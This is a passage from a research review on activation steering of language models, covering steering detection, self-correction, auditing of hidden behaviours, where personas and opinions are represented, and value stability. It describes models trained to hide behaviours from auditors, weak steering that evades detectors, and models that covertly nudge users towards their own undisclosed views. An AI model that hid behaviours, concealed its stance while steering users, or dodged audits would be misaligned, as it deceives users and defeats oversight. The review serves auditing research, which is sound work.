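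Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to detect concepts steered into them, training on 500 concepts and testing on 121 new ones. Before fine-tuning, no model detected more than 8.1% of the concepts. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and correctly named 71.2%, while the weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm on the unsteered test prompts.

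The low figure for untrained models may not hold in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that untrained open models detected injected vectors at moderate rates, also without false positives. It also reports that detecting a vector and identifying its concept rely on largely separate mechanisms, so a model may detect a vector without being able to name the concept.

Whether a vector is detectable depends on how far it stands out from the ordinary variation in activations between prompts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa express this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

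SNR = *α* √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*)

Here *v* is the steering vector, *α* is its strength and Σ is a table of how much the activations normally vary and how they vary together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which the activations usually vary little. If they vary equally in every direction, with a standard deviation of *σ*, the formula reduces to *α* × the length of *v* / *σ*. For example, if *α* × the length of *v* is 10 and *σ* is 5, the SNR is 2.

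The formula comes from the best possible test for a known vector, assuming that activations follow a normal distribution. This test reduces each activation to a single score, and steering raises the average score by SNR standard deviations. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off, which has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the unsteered average to keep false alarms at 1%. The detection rate is then 9% at an SNR of 1, 37% at an SNR of 2 and 95% at an SNR of 4. Doubling the steering strength doubles the SNR, so it can raise the detection rate from 37% to 95%.

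A trained Gemma 2 9B showed this kind of threshold. It detected none of the vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. The formula explains why a threshold exists, but this one was even sharper than it predicts. Fitting the formula to the two higher figures implies a detection rate of about 29% at a strength of 0.5 and false alarms on about 10% of unsteered prompts, but both were zero.

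Because of the threshold, even a model trained to detect steering could miss a weak vector added by an operator. It also tends to miss vectors that point in directions unlike those in its training.

Training models to detect steering didn't make them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors to push five models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions, and every trained model gave the intended wrong answer more often than its untrained version. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. The training also had severe side effects. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B went from answering 1% of harmful requests to 23%, even without steering.

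A model can sometimes recover from steering without such training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. Llama restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Telling Llama to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

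Reading off-topic text is enough to trigger these restarts, so the model doesn't need to detect the vector itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in the matching comparison (2% to 3%). Something else may help the model stay on topic afterwards, since its own corrections worked better than ordinary on-topic text of the same length.

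Self-correction is a poor defence against covert steering. The researchers made the vectors strong enough that the average first attempt scored only 30 out of 100, whereas a covert operator would keep the answer relevant. If steering only makes an answer about repotting a fern slightly warmer, nothing in the reply would prompt the model to start again.

### Do some behaviours give themselves away sooner?

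Neither the self-correction study nor *Steering Awareness* tests the six behavioural dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma detected between 86.7% and 95.0% of vectors in each of five groups: everyday objects, abstract ideas, verbs and adjectives, technical formats, and foreign words. These similar rates suggest that detection depends little on an injected concept's subject, but they do not directly show whether a model would notice a push towards politeness sooner than one towards conservatism.

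Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison for auditors in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made 10 guesses about what was wrong. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The table shows four results relevant to the dimensions compared here.

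| Hidden behaviour | Nearest dimension | Runs in which chat alone revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | Refusal | 60 of 64 |
| Always flatters the user | Sentiment and honesty | Reliably found (no count given) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | Honesty | 17 of 64 |
| Doubts AI regulation when discussing specific laws | Political stance | 1 of 16, on one type of model |

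How often each behaviour appears explains these results better than a ranking from refusal as the most noticeable to politics as the least. Flattery shows up in almost any conversation, but the slant on regulation appears only when the agent asks about particular laws. When other tools pointed the agent towards the subject, it found that slant in up to 15 of 16 runs. None of the 14 behaviours concerns length.

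An auditor can also notice a change in tone but report the wrong problem. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

Auditors may also have missed some behaviours because the models rarely showed them, even if the auditing was sound. When *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from this collection against an unmodified Qwen3 14B, only 7 clearly showed their stated behaviour, and its auditing method worked on all 7. The counts in the table come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more often than the original model did, so weak behaviours are a less likely explanation for those misses.

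Studies that directly compare whether people first notice changes in tone, length, slant or refusal are hard to find. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), users described shifts in a chatbot's personality as vivid, and one said it went from "borderline rude" to "respectful". But they had chosen the settings themselves, so this is weak evidence about whether people notice covert changes.

Tone can also make it harder for users to notice that a chatbot disagrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most people could tell whether a chatbot agreed with them, but they were less accurate when it disagreed. The paper suggests that the chatbot's respectful manner made the disagreement less obvious. If that is right, an operator who wants to hide a chatbot's political slant has a reason to steer its tone too.

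People seem to underestimate sycophancy too. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) measured how far chatbots moved towards their users' opinions during a conversation. Users perceived a much smaller shift than actually occurred. They also rated personalised and standard chatbots about equally sycophantic, at 4.4 and 4.6 on a nine-point scale, although the personalised ones had moved further.

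## Where style, persona and opinion are represented inside a model

People often describe style as a model's surface layer and values as a deeper one, using "layer" in any of three senses. It can mean a position in the network, such as layer 14 of 32. It can mean a stage of training, either pretraining on a vast amount of general text or the later post-training that teaches the model to act as an assistant. Or it can refer to how easily a behaviour changes, with "shallow" behaviours shifting with little effort. These don't have to coincide, so a behaviour could form early in pretraining, show up late in the network and still be easy to steer.

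Where a trait is represented in the network matters to a covert operator because activation steering is applied at particular points. If style and opinion were represented in different places, an operator might be able to change one without affecting the other.

### A few attention heads carry much of a persona

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce six traits in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: evil, sycophancy, making things up, humour, passion and helplessness. They built a mean-difference vector for each trait at many points in the network and compared the directions. The direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply when one attention component added its output (at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and hardly changed after that.

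An attention component's output is the sum of what its heads contribute, so the trait vector at that point is also a sum, with one part from each head. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by

score of head *i* = *v*ᵢ · *v*,

where *v*ᵢ is the head's part and *v* is the total. The scores of all the heads add up to the squared length of *v*. If *v* has a length of 10 and one head contributes a part of length 6 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the total, that head accounts for 10 × 6 × 0.8 = 48 of the 100 points.

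In each model, the same three attention heads scored highly for all six traits. When Qwen was prompted to play a persona, silencing the high-scoring heads in layer 20 and then in two other layers made the trait score fall sharply, while coherence and general knowledge held steady. Silencing random heads had no such effect. Because the test also silenced heads other than the original three, it doesn't show that those three account for the whole effect.

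Steering only the three heads usually preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues measured the average trait score they could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, the score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual method of adding a vector at the end of a layer. They tested both strengthening and suppressing each trait, and steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

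The three exceptions in Llama were steering towards evil, sycophancy and making things up. For making things up, steering the heads scored only 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream just after the attention component. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour depends partly on the components that handle facts and instructions, and not only on style. That explanation would separate honesty from tone, but Qwen's results don't fit it, because steering its three heads was also the most effective way to make it invent things.

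None of the six traits is a political opinion, so these experiments can't show whether opinions come from the same heads. The single site may also be specific to small models, since several attention layers contained heads of this kind in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Even for the same traits, the position varied between models, from layer 20 in Qwen (about 71% of the way through) to layer 14 in Llama (44%). Studies using other methods found persona information at other depths. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain) found that early multi-layer perceptrons enrich the model's representation of the words that describe a persona, and that middle attention layers use the result to shape the answer. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between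 personas only in the final third of the layers, where political ideologies were more distinct from each other than some ethical views were.

These findings may be compatible. A model has to process a persona's description before the persona can affect the answer, and the effects can build up in the residual stream from layer to layer. A persona can therefore appear to be in the early, middle or late layers, depending on how researchers look for it.

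### Persona directions appear early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested when such directions form, using 17 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B that its developers saved during training. A model at this stage only continues text and doesn't follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex as, for example, malicious or kind, and had the model continue a sentence about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. They built a mean-difference vector from the coherent continuations that showed the intended character.

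Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, but the method works only once the model can write coherently. The four traits became steerable at different rates. Steering towards evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion of the roughly 6 trillion tokens, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining.

Adding any vector of that size might disturb a half-trained model, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two controls at five snapshots. One was a random vector of the same length, and the other came from the same texts as the real vector but with the labels "malicious" and "kind" shuffled. Both had effects near zero, and the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points out of 100.

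The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished assistant. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the model expressed each trait. Training on example answers weakened impoliteness, and preference training weakened evil and sycophancy. The results broadly held for a second model, Apertus 8B, except that its early evil vectors had almost no effect on the finished assistant. *The Assistant Axis* similarly concludes that post-training moves a model towards one region of possible personas but ties it there only loosely.

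Humour, the trait closest to pure style, formed last, while a disposition to harm people ("evil") was among the first to form. This order doesn't fit the idea that a model acquires style first and values later. However, "evil" here is a stock villain, common in web text. A considered political opinion, such as one on rent caps, might form much later, but the study didn't test any.

### One direction can strengthen different personas

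If a model can play many characters, each might have its own internal representation of what it prefers, or they might all share one. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to do. From these choices they calculated a utility, or degree of preference, for each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activation *x* at the end of the request:

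predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

The trained weights *w* form a direction in the space of activations, and *b* is a constant. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87.

The direction also controlled which task Gemma chose. Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from those of the second. From the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction had no effect.

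The probe was trained on the default assistant, so it might have captured only the assistant's tastes. An evil persona is a good test of this because its preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe for the assistant's tastes alone should therefore predict the evil persona's choices slightly worse than chance, but its predictions had a weak positive correlation of 0.24 with those choices. Steering along the same direction also controlled the choices of all six prompted personas, moving the average chance of choosing a given option from about 5% to 95%.

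In free text, the direction's effect depended on the persona. Steering raised a judge's rating of evilness from 3.1 to 4.9 under the evil persona, but under the default assistant the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength. The direction seems to represent something like "favoured by the current character".

"Strengthens the active persona" is still only a rough description. With strong positive steering, the default assistant turned down work as beneath it, which a stronger version of a helpful assistant wouldn't do. Some of the rise in evilness may also come from weaker refusals, since the unsteered model refused to play the villain when asked what makes a meaningful life.

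The sharing of representations between personas also has limits. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 122B to take on a sadistic persona, the default assistant's preference probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, so it barely transferred. Probes did transfer to 11 milder characters that other researchers had fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B. A fine-tuned persona may therefore reuse the assistant's representation of preference in some models and rely on a separate one in others.

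### A political persona changes what counts as good

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether a persona changes a model's internal value judgements or only its wording. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. They placed each word on two scales, liberal to conservative and good to bad.

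With no persona, a word's closeness to "liberal" or "conservative" was unrelated to its closeness to "good" (correlation 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" when the model had the liberal persona (0.75), and words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" when it had the conservative persona (0.79). These patterns formed in the second half of the network, and the differences between the two personas were similar in all eight models tested.

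The change also affected probes for truth and morality, which Kozlowski and colleagues had trained on uncontroversial statements with no persona. On plain facts, the probes stayed accurate under both personas, although one probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. On contested claims, their readings depended on the persona. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona and below 50% with the conservative one.

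One sentence assigning a political persona changes what the model's activations associate with "good", at least while that sentence is in the prompt, so an operator can't adjust persona and value separately. How the model represents plain facts changes little, which suggests a boundary between factual knowledge and contested judgement rather than one between persona and value.

The persona also changes the side effects of steering. If one persona linked two concepts more closely than the other did, steering along the first concept usually had a larger effect on the second under that persona (correlation 0.69 across 1,056 pairs). An operator who checks for side effects only with the default assistant could therefore get different ones once a developer assigns a persona, and an auditor's probe could give misleading readings for the same reason.

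### Opinions that affect advice but not advocacy

A model can also have an opinion that its answers don't show. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues studied this in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) with 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They tested six models, three of which have downloadable weights (Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B).

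They first made each model pick a side on every question, six times, and treated its usual choice as its own position. In new conversations, they then made three kinds of request:

- to write the strongest argument for a given side
- to help the user think through a question, with the user leaning towards one side
- to advise the user on a decision of their own, again with a stated leaning

Each request came in two versions, one for each side. Two AI judges scored the answers from −4 to 4, and the researchers set the signs so that positive scores favour the model's own side. Let *a* be the score when the request favours the model's side and *b* the score when it favours the other. Then

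own influence = (*a* + *b*) / 2

ask influence = (*a* − *b*) / 2

For example, Claude Sonnet 5 took the position that it's fine to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply to a user who leaned the same way scored 1.5, and its reply to one who leaned the other way scored 2.0. The model's own influence is 1.75 and the user's is −0.25, so the model nudged both users towards the same answer.

When asked to argue a side, all six models argued it at nearly full strength, regardless of which side they had picked themselves. Ask influence averaged 3.87, and own influence was close to zero. The models behaved very differently when asked to help a user think through the policy questions.

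| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of position when forced to choose (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

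Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user's position, while Grok's answers depended about equally on its own position and the user's. Sonnet and Muse usually gave no verdict, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Since every model can argue either side, Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training rather than ability. That is plausible, but they compared finished models without varying the training.

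The models also pushed their own views least on politics and most on moral dilemmas, so an audit that covered only politics would understate this behaviour.

When the models had picked the opposite side from the user, they criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies, compared with 16% when they had picked the same side. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user's stated position, the model didn't disclose that it had a view of its own. Sonnet disclosed this in 42% of such replies, and no other model did in more than 9%.

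Not all of that 85% is covert steering. Grok answered "No" on cancelling student debt, whichever way the user leaned. It didn't call this its own opinion, but any disagreement with the user was obvious. The replies about rent are a better example of covert steering, because both users got what looked like a balanced discussion.

Pradhan and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a request matched the model's own side. On policy questions, the probe for Ministral was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user more closely than any other model's. Probes trained on four of the five subject areas also worked on the fifth, so they probably weren't just recognising left-wing or right-wing wording. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may partly track the general assistant persona.

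Steering against the model's own side reversed the advice in two of the three open models. Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it. Ministral's advice also reversed at full strength, although about half of its replies were garbled and the researchers excluded them. At half strength, 96% of its replies were usable, and they moved in the same direction. Muse's advice barely changed. Random vectors of the same size didn't reverse the advice in any model.

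The same steering had little effect when users asked the model to argue a given side, though Qwen's own influence rose from 0.03 to 0.50. So the model's position was readable in both situations but affected its answers mainly when it gave advice. An auditor who tests for bias by asking a model to argue both sides would probably miss the bias.

### A readable direction need not be the cause

Steering shows that a direction can change an answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. When Pradhan and colleagues removed the direction from the activations instead of steering along it, the advice stayed the same. They suggest the model encodes its position in more than one way. Gilg and colleagues got a similar result with Gemma, which made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs after they removed the preference direction. Removing a random direction changed more choices, so the preference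 direction is not essential.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't guarantee that steering will work. On Qwen 3.5 122B, the preference probe was even more accurate than on Gemma, with a correlation of 0.95, but steering along its direction moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with 10 pairs of tasks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment at many layers. In 59 of 60 combinations, the best direction for reading a concept wasn't the best for steering it.

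The best layer for reading a preference can also differ from the best layer for steering it. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, preferences were easiest to read at layer 32 but easiest to steer at layer 23, and steering had little effect beyond layer 35. This makes sense because information stays in the residual stream after later components have used it. A probe can still read it there, but changing it at that point is too late to affect the choice.

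*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in three multimodal models, the best layer for reading ranged from 29% of the way through the network to the very end, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. The steering range isn't a general rule, since Gemma's layer 23 is at 37%. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the best layer depends on the concept, and that a concept can be present in a form that a mean-difference vector can't steer.

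The effect of steering at a single layer can fade before it reaches the output, even if the concept is easy to read from that layer's activations. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering towards happiness at one such layer faded within a few layers and didn't change the model's behaviour. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

These studies don't establish whether opinions lie deeper in the network than style. The heads that carry style and persona are at 44% of the depth in one model and 71% in another, political personas change the second half of the network, and preferences are easiest to steer at 37% of the depth. These positions overlap, and they come from different methods and mostly different models. Even a clear difference in depth wouldn't show which behaviour is harder to change. An operator or auditor has to steer each behaviour and measure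 the answers to find that out.

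## Whether values hold when context and training change

Researchers have tested how stable a model's values are by rewording questions, changing the situation or training the model further, then checking whether its preferences stay the same.

### Three views of how firmly models hold values

One view is that developers add values as a thin layer late in training. It grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. They argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects supporters' evidence that developers can adapt a pretrained model with little data, by changing few of its weights, or without any training by controlling how it generates text.

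The same paper points out that vague terms such as "knowledge" left supporters and critics arguing about different things. It proposes a clearer definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result. But the 2023 hypothesis concerned abilities and formats, not values, so applying it to values means assuming that opposition to immigration is more like a format than like knowledge.

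If that assumption is right, a short prompt or a small dataset should change almost any value, and two datasets should be able to give the same pretrained model different values.

The opposite view is that models have a stable core of values. If so, a model's answers may differ from one run to the next, but they should vary around the same centre. The order of its priorities should stay the same across new wordings, formats and lengths, and an instruction should shift it only a little.

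It may also be that some values change easily while others hold. In that case, the same values should hold across different models and tests.

### A human survey for 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models. (This team is separate from the two Zhang teams that altered images.) They scored the answers on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: Power, Achievement, Hedonism, Stimulation, Self-direction, Universalism, Benevolence, Tradition, Conformity and Security. Power means status and control over others. Benevolence is concern for people close to you, and Universalism extends that concern to all people and nature.

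Each model answered every question in 625 situations, which combined four pressures at five strengths each. The pressures were economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and a person's place in a hierarchy.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain two tendencies that seem to conflict. "Swing" means giving different answers to the same subjective question. "Rigidity" means returning to the same stances across prompts, even after an instruction to correct them. To demonstrate both, they had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, predict the emoji for each of a set of tweets, five times per tweet. On more than half of the tweets, the five answers weren't all the same. They then calculated

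gap = consistency − accuracy,

where consistency is the share of runs that gave the most common answer and accuracy is the share that gave the right one. If a model picks a heart four times and a flame once, and the flame is right, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average gap was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.

The models often repeated the same wrong answer. This is weak evidence that values are rigid, because an emoji isn't a value and nobody told the models to correct themselves.

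The survey provides better evidence that models have a core set of values. The models' value profiles clustered together, mostly outside the range of national populations. Models that the team classed as closed were, on average, nearly twice as far from the human average as people typically are from each other. In a closer comparison of 21 models, 11 varied less than the population of any country did.

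That last comparison is biased towards finding a core, because it compares one model's answers in many situations with those of many different people. One person who filled in the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a whole country.

The scoring is also open to question. Five language models labelled each question with the values it measured, and all five linked the importance of friends to Stimulation and Conformity, though Benevolence seems a more natural choice.

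### Which values give way to circumstances

To measure the effect of each pressure on each value, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the size of the shift:

shift = |*χ*| × *p* − *γ* × *p*²

Here *p* is the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1, *χ* is the value's initial sensitivity to it, and *γ* sets how quickly the effect levels off. If *χ* is 0.4 and *γ* is 0.2, the shift is 0.15 at half strength and 0.20 at full strength, so doubling the pressure increases the shift by only a third. Ten values and four pressures give 40 sensitivities, which form the susceptibility matrix.

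Power, Stimulation and Hedonism changed most, while Universalism and Benevolence hardly changed. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the overall size of the matrix fell by 12%, but sensitivity to risk rose by 13%.

These results fit the view that some values hold better than others. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used prompts to steer ten models towards values from four theories, at specified intensities. Their results also fit this view, and they found that values, like answer length, can be easier to move in one direction than the other.

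### Why Power looks both easy and hard to move

Zhang and colleagues also steered two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on purpose. For each value, they looked for the cheapest intervention that produced a large enough shift, with a threshold based on typical differences between countries. They arranged the interventions in four levels:

1. a prompt
2. step-by-step reasoning
3. fine-tuning
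4. further pretraining

A prompt was enough to shift the value in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and value. Two needed step-by-step reasoning and four needed fine-tuning. None of these methods worked for Tradition in Qwen, so the researchers assigned it to further pretraining by default. They conclude that Power and Tradition are deeply rooted and that trying to shift them with prompts is futile.

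This conflicts with the experiment on situations, in which Power was among the easiest values to move. The table shows how far four values shifted, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The second test used a different dataset.

| Model | Value | Prompt | Prompt, second test | Fine-tuning on examples | Assigned level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Power | 0.165 | 0.335 | 0.835 | 3 |
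| Llama 3.2 3B | Tradition | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.551 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Universalism | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.390 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Benevolence | 0.600 | 0.342 | 0.763 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Power | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.835 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tradition | 0.192 | 0.194 | 0.227 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Universalism | 0.296 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Benevolence | 0.522 | 0.553 | 0.620 | 1 |

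Much of the conflict comes from an extra rule that assigned a value to level 3 if fine-tuning moved it much further than a prompt did, even when the prompt had worked. A prompt moved Qwen's Power score by 0.330, more than it moved Universalism, Conformity or Security, which are all at level 1. In a separate demonstration, where a prompt raised Qwen's Power score from 0.44 to 0.85, the team describes Power as a level 1 value.

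The Power score also looks coarse. Its shifts come in steps of about 0.165, as they would if it averaged two four-option questions. If that is how the score works, Llama's shift of 0.165 amounts to one answer moving by one option.

In the second test, prompts were enough for 17 of the 20 combinations. The exceptions were Tradition in both models and Security in Llama. The assigned levels correctly predicted the easiest method that worked in 14 cases, fewer than the 17 a developer would have got right by assuming that a prompt always works. The count of 17 may be too high, because a shift as small as 0.215 passed in the second test, while one of 0.240 failed in the first. With the first test's threshold, prompts would have been enough for 13 to 15.

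The two experiments probably also measure different things. The situations put a model under pressure without asking for any particular value, while a steering prompt targets one. The paper is inconsistent about this distinction, since it calculates the effect of prompts from the susceptibility matrix in one passage but measures it directly in an appendix, with a prompt written for the target value.

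Situations barely changed benevolence but prompts changed it a lot, which suggests that the table is the direct measurement of how easily a value can be steered. A model told that money is short may still put its friends first, then stop when instructed to be selfish. A value that looks stable across hundreds of situations can therefore still be easy to steer deliberately.

Tradition was the only value that resisted prompts in both models and both tests. This gives some support to the idea that particular values are harder to move, but the evidence comes from two small models and one questionnaire.

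### Most stances settle early in fine-tuning

Prompting a finished model can't show when it acquired its values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through the later stages of training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each free-text answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They compared the average probabilities before and after each stage.

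The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The team compared two popular instruction-following datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

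The datasets differed in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% of the examples related to the test questions were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. A developer who chooses between them to improve instruction-following also chooses a set of stances, probably without knowing it.

Bhatia and colleagues next tried three methods of preference training. DPO, the common method described earlier, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and penalises the main model for moving far from its starting point. SimPO also learns from pairs, but largely stops learning from a pair once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. The table shows the largest change in any of the three stances after training on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset.

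| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The team describes these changes as minimal. That is fair for most of them, but SimPO shifted stances on climate change more than Alpaca shifted them on immigration. Preference training did change stances, though less than fine-tuning on WildChat did.

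Stances may have changed so little because, in most of the standard pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took a similar stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. Someone who saw ordinary preference training change a model's style but not its stances could wrongly conclude that values are harder to change than style.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO had no effect. PPO probably had no effect because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, since weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

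The paper concludes that strongly contrasting data can override the stances a model learned in fine-tuning, but when the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration. DPO worked best when it pushed the model further in a direction the model already leaned. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on slanted economics answers.

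Each of the first two views is therefore partly right. Ordinary instruction data can set a stance quickly, as the surface view predicts, and the stance then tends to persist until someone trains directly against it. The study didn't examine what the models had learned in pretraining, so its results don't rule out a core of values formed then.

### The same model can rank values differently in long answers

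A model with stable priorities should rank values in the same order whether it answers in a word or a page. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested this on five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should reveal her health status. Telling people reflects values such as honesty and courage, while keeping quiet reflects privacy and independence. The dilemmas cover 301 values in total.

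For the short answers, the model only chose an action. Since each action reflects several values, Nair and Wang rated the values with a system designed for team games. The system estimates each player's skill from many games with different teams, because a single result doesn't show which player deserves the credit. Here the values are the players, and a value's rating rises when the model keeps choosing actions that reflect it.

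For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those for its preferred values first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. A value's score depended on how early it first appeared, averaged over the answers that mentioned it. If privacy first appears in the second of 10 arguments, its position in that answer is 0.2.

Rankings from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, and post-training modestly improved the match. Rankings from long answers with different numbers of arguments also agreed only weakly, although those from answers with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched those from answers with 5.

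This looks like evidence against a stable core, but noisy measurements would also produce a weak correlation. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement. Two rankings that are actually identical would correlate at 0.49 if they were measured with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Noise is a serious possibility here because many of the 301 values overlap and some probably appear in few dilemmas. Nair and Wang also found that repeated long answers from the same model didn't always agree well, especially for one of the five families.

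The order in which a model lists arguments may not reveal much about its priorities either. Pradhan and colleagues found that models' own positions affected their advice but hardly affected arguments they wrote on request, and a list of arguments may be more like those requested arguments than like advice.

The result gives auditors another reason to test in more than one format, whatever its cause. An operator who makes answers longer, which seems a purely stylistic change, may also alter which values take priority in them.

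### Training one value changes others

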